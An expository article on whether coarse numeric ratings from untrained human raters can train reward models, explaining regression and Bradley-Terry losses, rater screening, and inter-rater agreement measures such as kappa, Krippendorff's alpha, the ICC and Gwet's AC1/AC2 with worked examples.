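# Reliability of coarse numeric rating scales for training reward models

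## How raters' scores become training data for a reward model

A reward model is trained on human judgements to give a response a numeric score for quality. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as a three-step process. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements of its responses and train a reward model on those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards.

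The human judgements come in two main forms. A rating, or score, is a number that a rater gives to one response on a fixed scale of a few points, such as 0 to 4 or 1 to 7. A pairwise choice records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater thinks is better, and sometimes by how much, such as "slightly better". People with little or no training often supply the scores, and they often disagree. It is an open question whether their scores carry enough signal to train a reward model.

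### One prompt, two answers, five points

The chip company NVIDIA has published the instructions that its raters followed for HelpSteer2, a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two scored responses each. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, asked for a helpfulness score on this scale (the wording is condensed):

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Extremely helpful, fully in the spirit of the request |
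| 3 | Mostly helpful, with some room for improvement |
| 2 | Partially helpful, but misses the overall goal in some way |
| 1 | Borderline unhelpful, though still usable in a small way |
| 0 | Not useful at all |

In one worked example in the instructions, the prompt gives a short paragraph about a song by the band Rudimental and asks whether the paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The instructions give the response "No" a 4 and the response "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." a 3.

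Both responses are true and get full marks on a separate scale for correctness. The one-word answer presumably scores higher because the user asked for a yes or a no. A careful rater could still give both a 4 without contradicting the wording of the five points. In a harder example, a user asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema, and the response says that body and soul may be tainted and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. The instructions give this response a 1 for helpfulness, but many people would probably have given it a 0.

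### Training on the score itself

The direct way to use a score is regression: train the model to predict it. Wang and colleagues start from an existing language model and add one small layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the end of the response into a number. (They predict five numbers, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but one is enough to show the method.) Training then minimises the mean squared error:

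$$L_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r_\theta(x_i, y_i) - s_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of scored responses, $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is a response to it, and $s_i$ is the response's score. If several raters scored the same response, $s_i$ is typically the average of their scores and need not be a whole number. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $r_\theta(x_i, y_i)$ is the reward the model outputs with those parameters.

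Suppose the model, partway through training, outputs 3.4 for "No" and 3.1 for the full sentence. The targets are 4 and 3, so the errors are −0.6 and +0.1, the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.01, and the mean squared error is 0.185. The model already ranks the two responses correctly, but regression still pushes the first reward up because it is below its target of 4.

### Training on the difference between two responses

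The more common method uses only the order. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which assigns every item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Lambert derives the training loss by writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

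$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a prompt $x$, call the response that the rater preferred $y_c$ (chosen) and the other $y_r$ (rejected). The loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the rater's actual choice:

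$$L_{\text{BT}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\bigr)$$

If the preferred response has a reward of 3.4 and the other has 3.1, the difference is 0.3, the probability is about 0.57 and the loss is about 0.55. If training widens the difference to 2, the loss falls to about 0.13. If the model instead scores the preferred response 0.3 lower than the other, the loss is about 0.85. The loss depends only on the difference, so rewards of −10.0 and −10.3 would give the same loss as 3.4 and 3.1.

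Wang and colleagues point out that adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone to every reward does not change the Bradley-Terry loss. The two responses in each pair share a prompt, so $f(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. A reward of 4 on one prompt therefore need not indicate a better response than a reward of 2 on another. The loss captures within-prompt differences (quality differences among responses to one prompt) but leaves between-prompt differences (differences in average quality from one prompt to another) undetermined.

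Wang and colleagues say one advantage of regression is that its rewards can be compared across prompts. These comparisons are valid only to the extent that raters mean the same thing by a 3 on a song question and a 3 on a medical one, and no loss function can guarantee that.

### Scores convert to choices, but choices do not convert to scores

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt turns them into a choice. For example, 4 minus 3 is positive, so "No" is the chosen response. Wang and colleagues converted their own training data this way for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model. They discarded every pair with equal scores, which removed more than a quarter of the roughly 10,100 pairs and left 7,221.

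The conversion usually throws away the size of the difference as well. Meta's Llama 2 team found a way to keep it, by placing a margin $m$ inside the loss:

$$L_{\text{margin}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r) - m\bigr)$$

If the chosen response scored 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin $m$ is 3, and the model has to separate the two rewards by more before the loss becomes small. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin term after its improvements diminished, and that the most common practice is still to reduce scores to chosen and rejected labels.

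Choices between responses cannot be converted into scores. "The first response is better" is consistent with scores of 4 and 3, of 1 and 0, and of 4 and 0. If the rater also states how strong the preference is, that narrows down the possible gap between the two scores but does not determine either score. More choices on the same prompt can place all its responses on one scale, but the zero point stays arbitrary, for the same reason that $f(x)$ cancels above.

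A choice computed from scores can also differ from the choice the same raters make when asked directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two responses and then choose between them. In 45.5% of the cases where the two helpfulness scores were equal, the raters still consistently preferred one response.

### Who the raters are

In the strict sense, an untrained rater has had at most written instructions, with no practice against agreed scores and no screening. This includes crowdworkers who open a task and start scoring, and contractors who have only read a guideline, however long. Among raters for the well-known datasets, the volunteers who scored responses for quality, creativity and humour in Open Assistant, a worldwide crowdsourcing project, probably come closest to this definition.

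Most of the raters behind published results have had more preparation. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used about 200 contractors in the United States, hired through the data vendor Scale AI. Candidates completed preliminary assignments, including an English assessment, and those who passed took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters from the same vendor, based its screening on the earlier project's, and heavily filtered the scores afterwards.

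For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course and gave them a one-hour interactive training session. They kept the instructions deliberately generic and never defined "quality". The training left these raters better prepared than crowdworkers, but the instructions gave them less guidance than NVIDIA's contractors had.

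Experts differ from other raters in knowing the subject of the prompt, which practice with a scale does not teach. The HelpSteer2 raters had passed a screening but lacked expertise in programming, so Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts containing code and told raters to skip any that remained.

An agreement figure describes a particular group of raters working under particular instructions. A high figure from HelpSteer2 is no evidence that untrained raters would do as well. Other raters might also use the same scale reliably even if crowdworkers' agreement is low. Results on this subject are nearly impossible to interpret without knowing who did the scoring.

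### Why laboratories train on comparisons

OpenAI collected both rankings and numeric ratings for InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for RLHF on general instructions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) collected rankings of model outputs. These rankings trained the reward model, according to Scale AI, which recruited some of the raters. A ranking of $k$ responses yields $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking four responses gives six comparisons. The same raters also judged responses on 12 axes, including overall quality on a scale of 1 to 7, according to Dsouza and Kovatchev. OpenAI used this coarse score for evaluation.

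Similarly, raters in Anthropic's early work marked their preference between two responses on an eight-point scale, and the developers then reduced the answer to a binary signal for training. Dsouza and Kovatchev trace the practice of training only on binary comparisons to that work and to Llama 2.

There are several reasons for collecting comparisons instead of scores, some better than others. The most cited is that comparisons are more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev treat this as an assumption the field inherited, and their own raters agreed about equally well in both formats. Lambert offers the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is a reason to collect judgements instead of human-written answers, and it applies to scoring as much as to comparing.

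A stronger argument for comparisons is that nobody has to define helpfulness, and two raters can train the same Bradley-Terry model without meaning the same thing by a 3. Wang and colleagues objected to leaving helpfulness undefined when they introduced HelpSteer. They called reliance on unexplained preferences intellectually unsatisfying and warned that a model trained that way may learn to reward length, since raters tend to prefer longer responses.

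They also argued that scoring takes raters less work. Comparing every pair among four responses takes six judgements, whereas scoring each response takes four, and the gap grows with the number of responses. The argument is weaker against InstructGPT's procedure, where a rater ranks the whole group once.

NVIDIA's researchers trained a regression model to predict the raters' scores in HelpSteer2, and in June 2024 it led the RewardBench benchmark. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and it counts how often a reward model gives the better response the higher reward. It therefore tested how well the model ordered pairs of responses, but not whether the absolute level of its scores was accurate.

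### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Reward models are still usually trained on comparisons. In January 2025, Dsouza and Kovatchev described binary preference data as the basis of the reward model in most contemporary language models. Lambert writes in the September 2026 version of his book that reward models are commonly trained on relative orderings, with scores often kept as metadata.

Raters most often compare two responses on a short numeric scale, for instance from 1 for "A is much better" through 3 for a tie to 5 for "B is much better". This score records how the two responses compare and does not measure how good either one is. The term "five-point Likert scale" can mislead because it is usually used both for this task and for rating a single response.

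Scores have come back into use because language models now produce them in bulk. UltraFeedback, an influential dataset of judgements by GPT-4, contains scores for several responses to each prompt. Its users typically take the highest-scoring response as chosen and pair it with a random lower-scoring one. Wang and colleagues did something similar with a reward model trained on human scores for about 21,000 responses. They generated ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, computed a weighted sum of predicted helpfulness, correctness and coherence for each response, and trained on the best and worst of every ten. Any systematic errors the reward model had picked up presumably carried over to its scores for the 200,000 new responses.

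It is hard to establish how much of this happens inside the leading laboratories. Lambert calls the collection of human data one of the most opaque parts of the process and says the balance between human and model judgements in the latest systems is unknown. By his account, the laboratories still guard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the largest recent public collections come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Much of the public evidence on human scores therefore comes from one company, using screened contractors from one vendor.

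### The argument against scores from untrained raters

Dataset builders often worry that noisy judgements will ruin a reward model. Wang and colleagues, explaining why they needed high-quality data for HelpSteer2-Preference, invoke the adage "garbage in, garbage out" and warn that the ratio of signal to noise may be too low for a model to learn anything useful. Applied to coarse scores from untrained raters, the worry becomes an argument with three premises:

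1. Untrained raters agree little when they score responses on a scale of a few points.
2. Low agreement means that the scores are mostly error.
3. Scores that are mostly error cannot train a reward model.

If all three premises hold, coarse scores from untrained raters are useless for training a reward model. Scores are "mostly error" when less than half of their variation comes from real differences between responses. Anyone who wants to keep using such scores has to show that at least one premise is false.

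## What agreement coefficients measure

The first premise is that untrained raters agree little, and whether it holds depends partly on how one measures agreement. Suppose two raters score the same four responses on a scale of 0 to 4. Rater A gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3. The two put the responses in the same order and the same distance apart, but B is always one point harsher. On these eight scores the common coefficients range from −0.23 to 1:

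| Coefficient | Value | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | Any difference |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | Any difference, after an allowance for chance |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | The square of each difference |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.71 | The square of each difference |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one rater | 0.77 | Rater severity and leftover error |
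| ICC, absolute agreement, average of two | 0.87 | The same, halved by averaging |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | Leftover error only |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | Departures from a straight line |

### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which both raters give the same score:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{number of responses with identical scores}}{N}$$

A looser version also counts scores one point apart as agreement, which would raise the figure in the example from 0% to 100%. Neither version corrects for matches that happen by chance. Two people who scored at random would sometimes match, and they would match often if both nearly always chose the same score.

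The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_A(c)\,p_B(c)$$

Here $p_A(c)$ is the share of A's scores that equal $c$, and $P_e$ is how often the two raters would match if each gave every score as often as before but ignored the responses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate and negative for agreement below it. In the example, each rater uses four scores equally often, and both use 1, 2 and 3. So $P_e = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{16} = 0.1875$, and kappa is $-0.1875/0.8125 = -0.23$.

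By this measure, A and B agree less than two people scoring at random would. This is misleading on a quality scale, because the measure treats a 3 against a 4 as just as large a disagreement as a 0 against a 4. It would be sensible for unordered categories, such as types of disease, where no two categories are closer than any others. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, has the same weakness on quality scales.

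### Counting the size of a disagreement

Quadratic weighted kappa replaces matches with squared differences:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j (a_i-b_j)^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared difference between the raters' scores for the same response, which is 1 in the example. The denominator is the average squared difference between each of A's scores and every one of B's, including those for other responses. The 16 squared differences add up to 56, so the denominator is 3.5 and the coefficient is $1 - 1/3.5 = 0.71$.

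Squaring is a choice. With linear weights, where a two-point gap costs twice as much as a one-point gap instead of four times as much, the same scores give 0.33. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the weights. (NVIDIA used quadratic weights for HelpSteer2.)

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. $D_o$ measures how far apart the raters' scores for the same response are, and $D_e$ measures how far apart scores paired at random would be. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two scores, and the interval version uses the squared difference. With that measure, $D_o$ is again 1. $D_e$ is the average squared difference among all 28 pairs of the eight scores, whoever gave them, which is about 3.43, so alpha is 0.71. Alpha works for any number of raters and can be calculated when scores are missing, which suits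 crowdsourced data, where each worker usually scores only a few of the responses.

Alpha also has a nominal version, which treats all disagreements alike. When two raters score everything, it is roughly equivalent to Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, describes the two as equivalent. Nominal alpha for A and B is −0.12, which differs from their kappa because alpha pools the raters' scores and adjusts for small samples.

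### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation comes closest to the definition of reliability as the share of variation that reflects real differences between responses. It starts from a model of how a score comes about:

$$s_{ij} = \mu + t_i + c_j + e_{ij}$$

Rater $j$'s score for response $i$ is an overall average $\mu$, plus the true quality of the response relative to that average ($t_i$), plus the rater's leniency or severity ($c_j$), plus whatever is left over ($e_{ij}$). Each of the last three terms has a variance, and the two main versions of the ICC differ in whether the rater's variance counts as error:

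$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

For A and B, the estimates are $\sigma_t^2 = 1.67$, $\sigma_c^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 0$. Consistency is therefore 1, and absolute agreement is $1.67/2.17 = 0.77$. A third version, suited to data in which different raters score each response, cannot separate severity from leftover error. It gives 0.74 here.

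The consistency ICC is slightly stricter than correlation. If one rater gives 1, 2 and 3 and another gives 0, 2 and 4, the correlation is 1 but the consistency ICC is 0.8, because the second rater's scores are twice as far apart.

These formulas describe the score of a single rater. Averaging $k$ raters divides the error variances in the denominator by $k$, which raises the coefficient. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.50 for ten laypeople and 0.49 for five clinicians who rated language models' answers to medical cases. Both figures are for the average of the whole panel, which implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.09 for the laypeople and 0.16 for the clinicians. The two groups scored different qualities, so the difference between them is not a clean test of expertise. But a developer who mistook the 0.50 for a single-rater figure and bought one layperson's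 score per response would get scores with about nine-tenths of their variance due to error.

### The coefficient depends on the responses

Suppose the raters' errors have a variance of 0.5 and no rater is systematically harsh or lenient. If the true quality of the responses has a variance of 1, the ICC is $1/(1+0.5) = 0.67$. If the same raters then score a more uniform set, with a true variance of 0.25, the ICC is $0.25/(0.25+0.5) = 0.33$. Error makes up a third of the variance in the first set of scores and two thirds in the second, although the raters were equally accurate both times.

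Real raters show the same effect. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), three English teachers scored 200 short stories by GPT-2, an early language model, from 1 to 5. All three agreed exactly on grammar for 24.5% of the stories and on relevance to the prompt for 25.5%. Yet alpha was 0.00 for grammar and 0.54 for relevance.

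GPT-2's grammar was nearly always good, so the grammar scores barely varied (standard deviation 0.62). Its stories often strayed from the prompt, and the relevance scores varied more (standard deviation 1.49). If these alphas are the interval version, the average squared difference between two teachers' scores was about 0.8 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance, so the teachers disagreed more about relevance even though its alpha was much higher.

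For a reward model, the relevant spread is among the responses it will have to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, these are usually several responses to one prompt from one language model, and they probably differ less than responses collected from many prompts and models. An ICC from a mixed collection combines within-prompt and between-prompt differences, so it may overstate how well the scores separate responses to a single prompt. A dataset builder could also raise the ICC by adding some terrible responses, without improving the raters.

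### High agreement with low kappa

A related effect is called kappa's paradox. Scale AI illustrates it with two reviewers who accept or reject 50 conference papers. Both accept 15, both reject 20, and they disagree on the other 15, so they agree 70% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.496 and kappa is 0.405. If both reviewers instead rejected ten of the papers they had both accepted, they would still agree 70% of the time. But both would then reject most papers, so chance agreement would rise to about 0.615 and kappa would fall to about 0.22.

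In 2008 the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different estimate of chance. He reasoned that raters guess mainly on hard cases, and that hard cases must be rare when nearly all the scores fall into one category. His coefficient AC1 keeps the formula for kappa but uses

$$P_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_c \pi_c(1-\pi_c)$$

where $q$ is the number of categories and $\pi_c$ is the share of all scores in category $c$. In Scale AI's example AC1 is 0.41 before the change and 0.52 after it, so it rises where kappa falls.

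AC2 adds partial credit for scores that are close but not equal. With quadratic weights, it is 0.77 for the four responses that A and B scored. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) applies AC2 to scores from 1 to 5. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) prefers AC1 and AC2 to kappa and alpha because some of its questions get the same answer almost every time, which can push kappa to zero or below.

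Whether AC1 solves the problem depends on what the coefficient is for. In an example from Artstein (2012), two coders label 1,000 cases "normal" or "paranoid". They agree that 990 are normal, and each labels a different five of the remaining ten paranoid. Raw agreement is 99%, but with the usual correction for chance it is about −0.005. AC1 would be 0.99.

The 0.99 fairly describes how often the coders give the same answer. But a classifier trained to recognise paranoia would have ten cases to learn from, and the coders disagree about every one of them. The −0.005 describes that situation much better. Training a reward model is closer to this second purpose. If nearly every response gets a 4, raters will agree often, but their agreement is little evidence that the scores can separate good responses from bad ones. Skewed scores are not unusual, and OpenAI's dataset of rated summaries has them.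 A low kappa or alpha on such data is a warning, although the cause may be the responses as much as the raters.

### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers usually judge these coefficients against one of two scales. In a 1977 *Biometrics* paper on categorical data, J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch called values up to 0.2 slight agreement, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis recommends discarding data below about 0.667, treating data between there and 0.80 as tentative, and accepting the rest.

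On Landis and Koch's scale, the agreement between A and B ranges from "poor" by Cohen's kappa to "substantial" by quadratic weighted kappa. On Krippendorff's scale, A and B's alpha of 0.71 supports only tentative conclusions. Medical researchers often call an ICC above 0.75 strong, and A and B's ICC is just above that. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), think weighted coefficients like alpha suit many annotation tasks better than kappa, but concede that their values are even harder to interpret.

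Most human evaluation of generated text fails Krippendorff's standard. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) surveyed 135 papers with human evaluations from specialist conferences on text generation. Only 24 reported agreement. Five papers used Krippendorff's alpha, which averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.90. Percent agreement was the most common measure, despite long-standing advice against it.

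Krippendorff was concerned with reproducibility, meaning whether other coders, working independently from the same instructions, would produce the same data. Content analysts draw conclusions directly from the codes, so errors in the codes can become errors in the findings. The thresholds were not designed for training data, where a model trained on many scores can average out some of the errors.

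Jean Carletta introduced kappa to computational linguistics in 1996, and according to Amidei and colleagues, Krippendorff's scale has been the field's standard since then. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta questioned how the field used it. They found that machine learning can tolerate data of low reliability as long as the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement has a pattern, the model learns it, and its measured performance looks better than it really is. So a dataset with an agreement coefficient of 0.5 might be usable, while a model trained on one at 0.8 might learn the raters' shared habits.

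In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues illustrate the danger in evaluation with an example. Suppose 90% of the labels in a test set are right. A perfect classifier scores 90% against them, but a classifier that is right only 80% of the time can also score 90% if it repeats all the errors in the labels. They warn that even datasets above the usual agreement thresholds can give misleading results.

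Scores can fail Krippendorff's test without being mostly error. Scores with an ICC of 0.6 would fail it, even though more than half of their variation would come from real differences. Low agreement supports the second premise only if it means a reliability below 0.5, for the raters and responses in question, on a coefficient that can be read as a share of variation. Exact agreement and unweighted kappa cannot be read that way. Artstein's handbook chapter on agreement recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data as well as to accept or reject an annotation scheme. A single overall coefficient can hide differences between raters and between easy and hard items.

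### Correlation or agreement

Amidei and colleagues argue that strict agreement is the wrong standard for judgments of language. Two people can hold different but equally valid opinions of how fluent or useful a text is, and some of those differences will persist under any guidelines because people differ in background and education. They consider it more important that judges are consistent relative to each other. If one judge is stricter than another, their scores can still rise and fall together. They recommend reporting a correlation coefficient alongside an agreement coefficient, and giving the correlation a central role.

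Their evidence includes Flickr-8k, a dataset in which three experts scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, below Krippendorff's threshold, but Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a correlation for ordered categories, was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second systematically scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second.

Krippendorff makes the standard argument that correlation does not measure agreement. Correlation tests whether one rater's scores are a linear function of another's, $Y = a + bX$, whereas agreement requires $Y = X$. James also objects that two raters' scores can correlate perfectly and still differ systematically, so correlation shows association but not reliability in the strict sense.

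Which coefficient matters for a reward model depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the developer uses them only to rank responses, and one rater scores all the responses in each comparison, B's harshness does no harm, because the difference between B's scores for any two responses is the same as the difference between A's scores for them. The correlation or consistency of 1 is then the relevant figure, and the 0.71 understates how useful the scores are.

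But crowdsourcing projects often split the work between raters. If A scores the second response and B scores the third, both responses get a 2, although both raters consider the third better. If B were two points harsher than A, the worse response would get the higher score. Absolute agreement matters in these cases. It also matters for a regression model trained on the raw scores, because the difference in severity becomes part of its targets.

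The gap between 0.52 and 0.98 also overstates the case for correlation, partly because Fleiss' kappa treats near misses on a four-point scale as full disagreements. In the example with A and B, switching from unweighted to quadratic weighted kappa raises the coefficient from −0.23 to 0.71, even though the weighted version still penalises B's harshness. Amidei and colleagues themselves criticise papers that use Fleiss' kappa on interval data.

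Gamma also tends to overstate agreement, as they acknowledge. It equals $(C-D)/(C+D)$, where $C$ is the number of pairs of responses that both judges put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. The formula leaves out pairs that either judge scores equally. A judge who gave 2, 2, 2 and 3 to the four responses in the example would have a gamma of 1 with rater A, even though three of the scores are the same. The Pearson correlation would be 0.77. Ties are common on a coarse scale, so gamma can hide much of the raters' failure to distinguish between responses.

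Their claim that disagreement mostly reflects valid differences of opinion has mixed support. Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers discuss the 60 stories on which they had disagreed most, leaving out likability because it is so subjective. When the teachers rescored the stories before the discussion, in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier score through an honest lapse. After discussion they reached a consensus on 80% of the stories. That looks more like correctable error than lasting differences of opinion, although the teachers may also have given way to be polite. The remaining disagreements came from differences in strictness, which correlation rightly ignores when one rater scores everything.

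### Published figures for crowd raters

Karpinska and colleagues also collected scores through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. Three workers scored each of 200 human-written stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance and likability, on a scale with labels only at its two ends. The first group of workers needed no qualifications. Later groups needed an approval rate above 90%, at least 1,000 approved tasks and a location in an English-speaking country. The researchers ran this stricter version on three days with different workers each time, and gave the same stories to the three teachers. The values of alpha were:

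| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, no qualifications | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Workers, all qualifications, day 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Workers, all qualifications, day 2 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Workers, all qualifications, day 3 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| English teachers | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

The workers without qualifications fit the definition of untrained raters, and the first premise clearly holds for them. If their alphas are read as shares of variation, at least 87% of the variation in a single worker's scores was error. Some workers were barely reading. Across the experiments, about 42% of the scores came from workers whose median time per task was under 40 seconds, and one prolific worker had a median of 13 seconds.

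The teachers' alphas are no higher than the workers' on the workers' better days, so the workers may not be the only cause of the low agreement. The human-written stories were mostly decent, which left little variation in quality for raters to agree on. On grammar, all three teachers gave the same score to 35.5% of the stories, compared with 15.5% for the workers on day 1, yet the workers' alpha was slightly higher. Experts can also have low alphas on more recent material. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median reliability among experts of 0.53 for empathy but only 0.28 for fluency.

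The workers' scores could be informative despite low agreement, depending on how the researchers presented the task. When separate groups of workers scored human-written and GPT-2 stories, their average scores did not reliably distinguish the two. The teachers' averages did, for everything except grammar. When new workers scored one story of each kind side by side, their average relevance scores were 3.49 for the human-written stories and 2.70 for GPT-2's, although the alphas were just 0.20 and 0.06. Each average included about 600 scores, enough to reveal a difference between the two kinds of story despite large errors in individual scores.

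Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports agreement on a seven-point helpfulness scale. Three raters judged each pair of responses from two models, across about 4,000 prompts, and Gwet's AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Agreement was lower when the models were close in quality, as with the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT, and higher when one was clearly better. This is probably another effect of spread, since raters have less to agree about when the responses are similar.

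Comparing these values with the much lower Mechanical Turk alphas means little, because AC2 and alpha treat skewed data differently. Meta's raters were also comparing pairs of responses, so their agreement does not show how closely their scores would have matched if they had rated each response on its own. Meta collected these judgements to evaluate its finished models, separately from its reward model training data.

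## Whether a rater's score is stable and measures quality

An agreement coefficient compares scores from different raters, so it does not show whether one rater would give the same score again a week later, or whether the score has much to do with quality. Both questions matter for the second premise, because low agreement means that scores are mostly error only if the disagreement is error.

The ICC model had one term for a response's standing among all raters and one for whatever was left over. Each of these mixes two different things. Leaving rater severity aside, the score that rater $j$ gives response $i$ on occasion $k$ is

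$$s_{ijk} = \mu + q_i + b_i + p_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of the response, $b_i$ is a bias that all the raters share, $p_{ij}$ is the rater's own lasting opinion of that response, and $e_{ijk}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose the four are unrelated and have variances of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1:

| Property | Terms that count as signal | Value |
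|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | $q$ and $b$ | 0.3 |
| Stability of one rater | $q$, $b$ and $p$ | 0.7 |
| Validity | $q$ | 0.2 |

In this example, the ICC is 0.3, which classes 70% of the variation as error. Less than half of that 70% comes from raters failing to reproduce their own judgements. The rest comes from opinions that raters hold consistently but don't share with other raters. A reward model built for one person should learn that person's opinions, but the developer of a model that serves everybody has to average them out over many raters, as with error.

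Lasting differences of opinion between raters are probably common. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judged whether one sentence follows from another and could pick several labels if they were unsure. They picked only one 83% of the time, and much of the variation was between people. This is only indirect evidence that each person's answers are stable, because someone can be sure of one answer today and sure of a different one next month.

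### Stable or unanimous, and still wrong

A rater's scores can be stable without measuring the quality the developer cares about. Suppose a user writes that their dog died this morning and asks what to do. One response lists the options for burial and cremation, and the other offers sympathy and then help with the arrangements. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would give the first a 4 and the second a 2 every time, even if the developer wanted emotional support to count.

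Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the word "helpful" to illustrate what psychologists call measurement non-invariance, where groups of raters interpret the same criterion differently. They concede that repeating the question cannot detect it. Researchers can instead interview raters about how they read the criteria, or look for responses that two groups score differently despite scoring alike overall.

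A preference for long answers is harder to detect when two raters share it, because they agree with each other as well as with themselves, which raises every coefficient in the previous section. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models and score the responses. Longer responses scored higher, even though the researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words to keep length from influencing the scores. Length, formatting and refusals together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores, so the shared bias was small in this study, but it could well be larger where nobody limits the length.

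Adding raters does not reduce a shared bias, since $b_i$ is the same for all of them. Detecting this bias requires an outside standard, such as checked facts or a set of responses whose quality ranking is already known.

### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political question, asked twice, months apart, often barely correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, which would explain why a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices.

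From this literature Ghafouri and colleagues derive four kinds of response:

| Kind | What the rater does | Signal | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having an opinion | None | Exclude or downweight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Weak | Improve the task, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the task or the scale, or pays no attention | None | Fix the task or screen raters |
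| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | Strongest | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues' best example of a non-attitude comes from PRISM. A participant typed "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the participant scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers could not think of any preference that would produce such scores.

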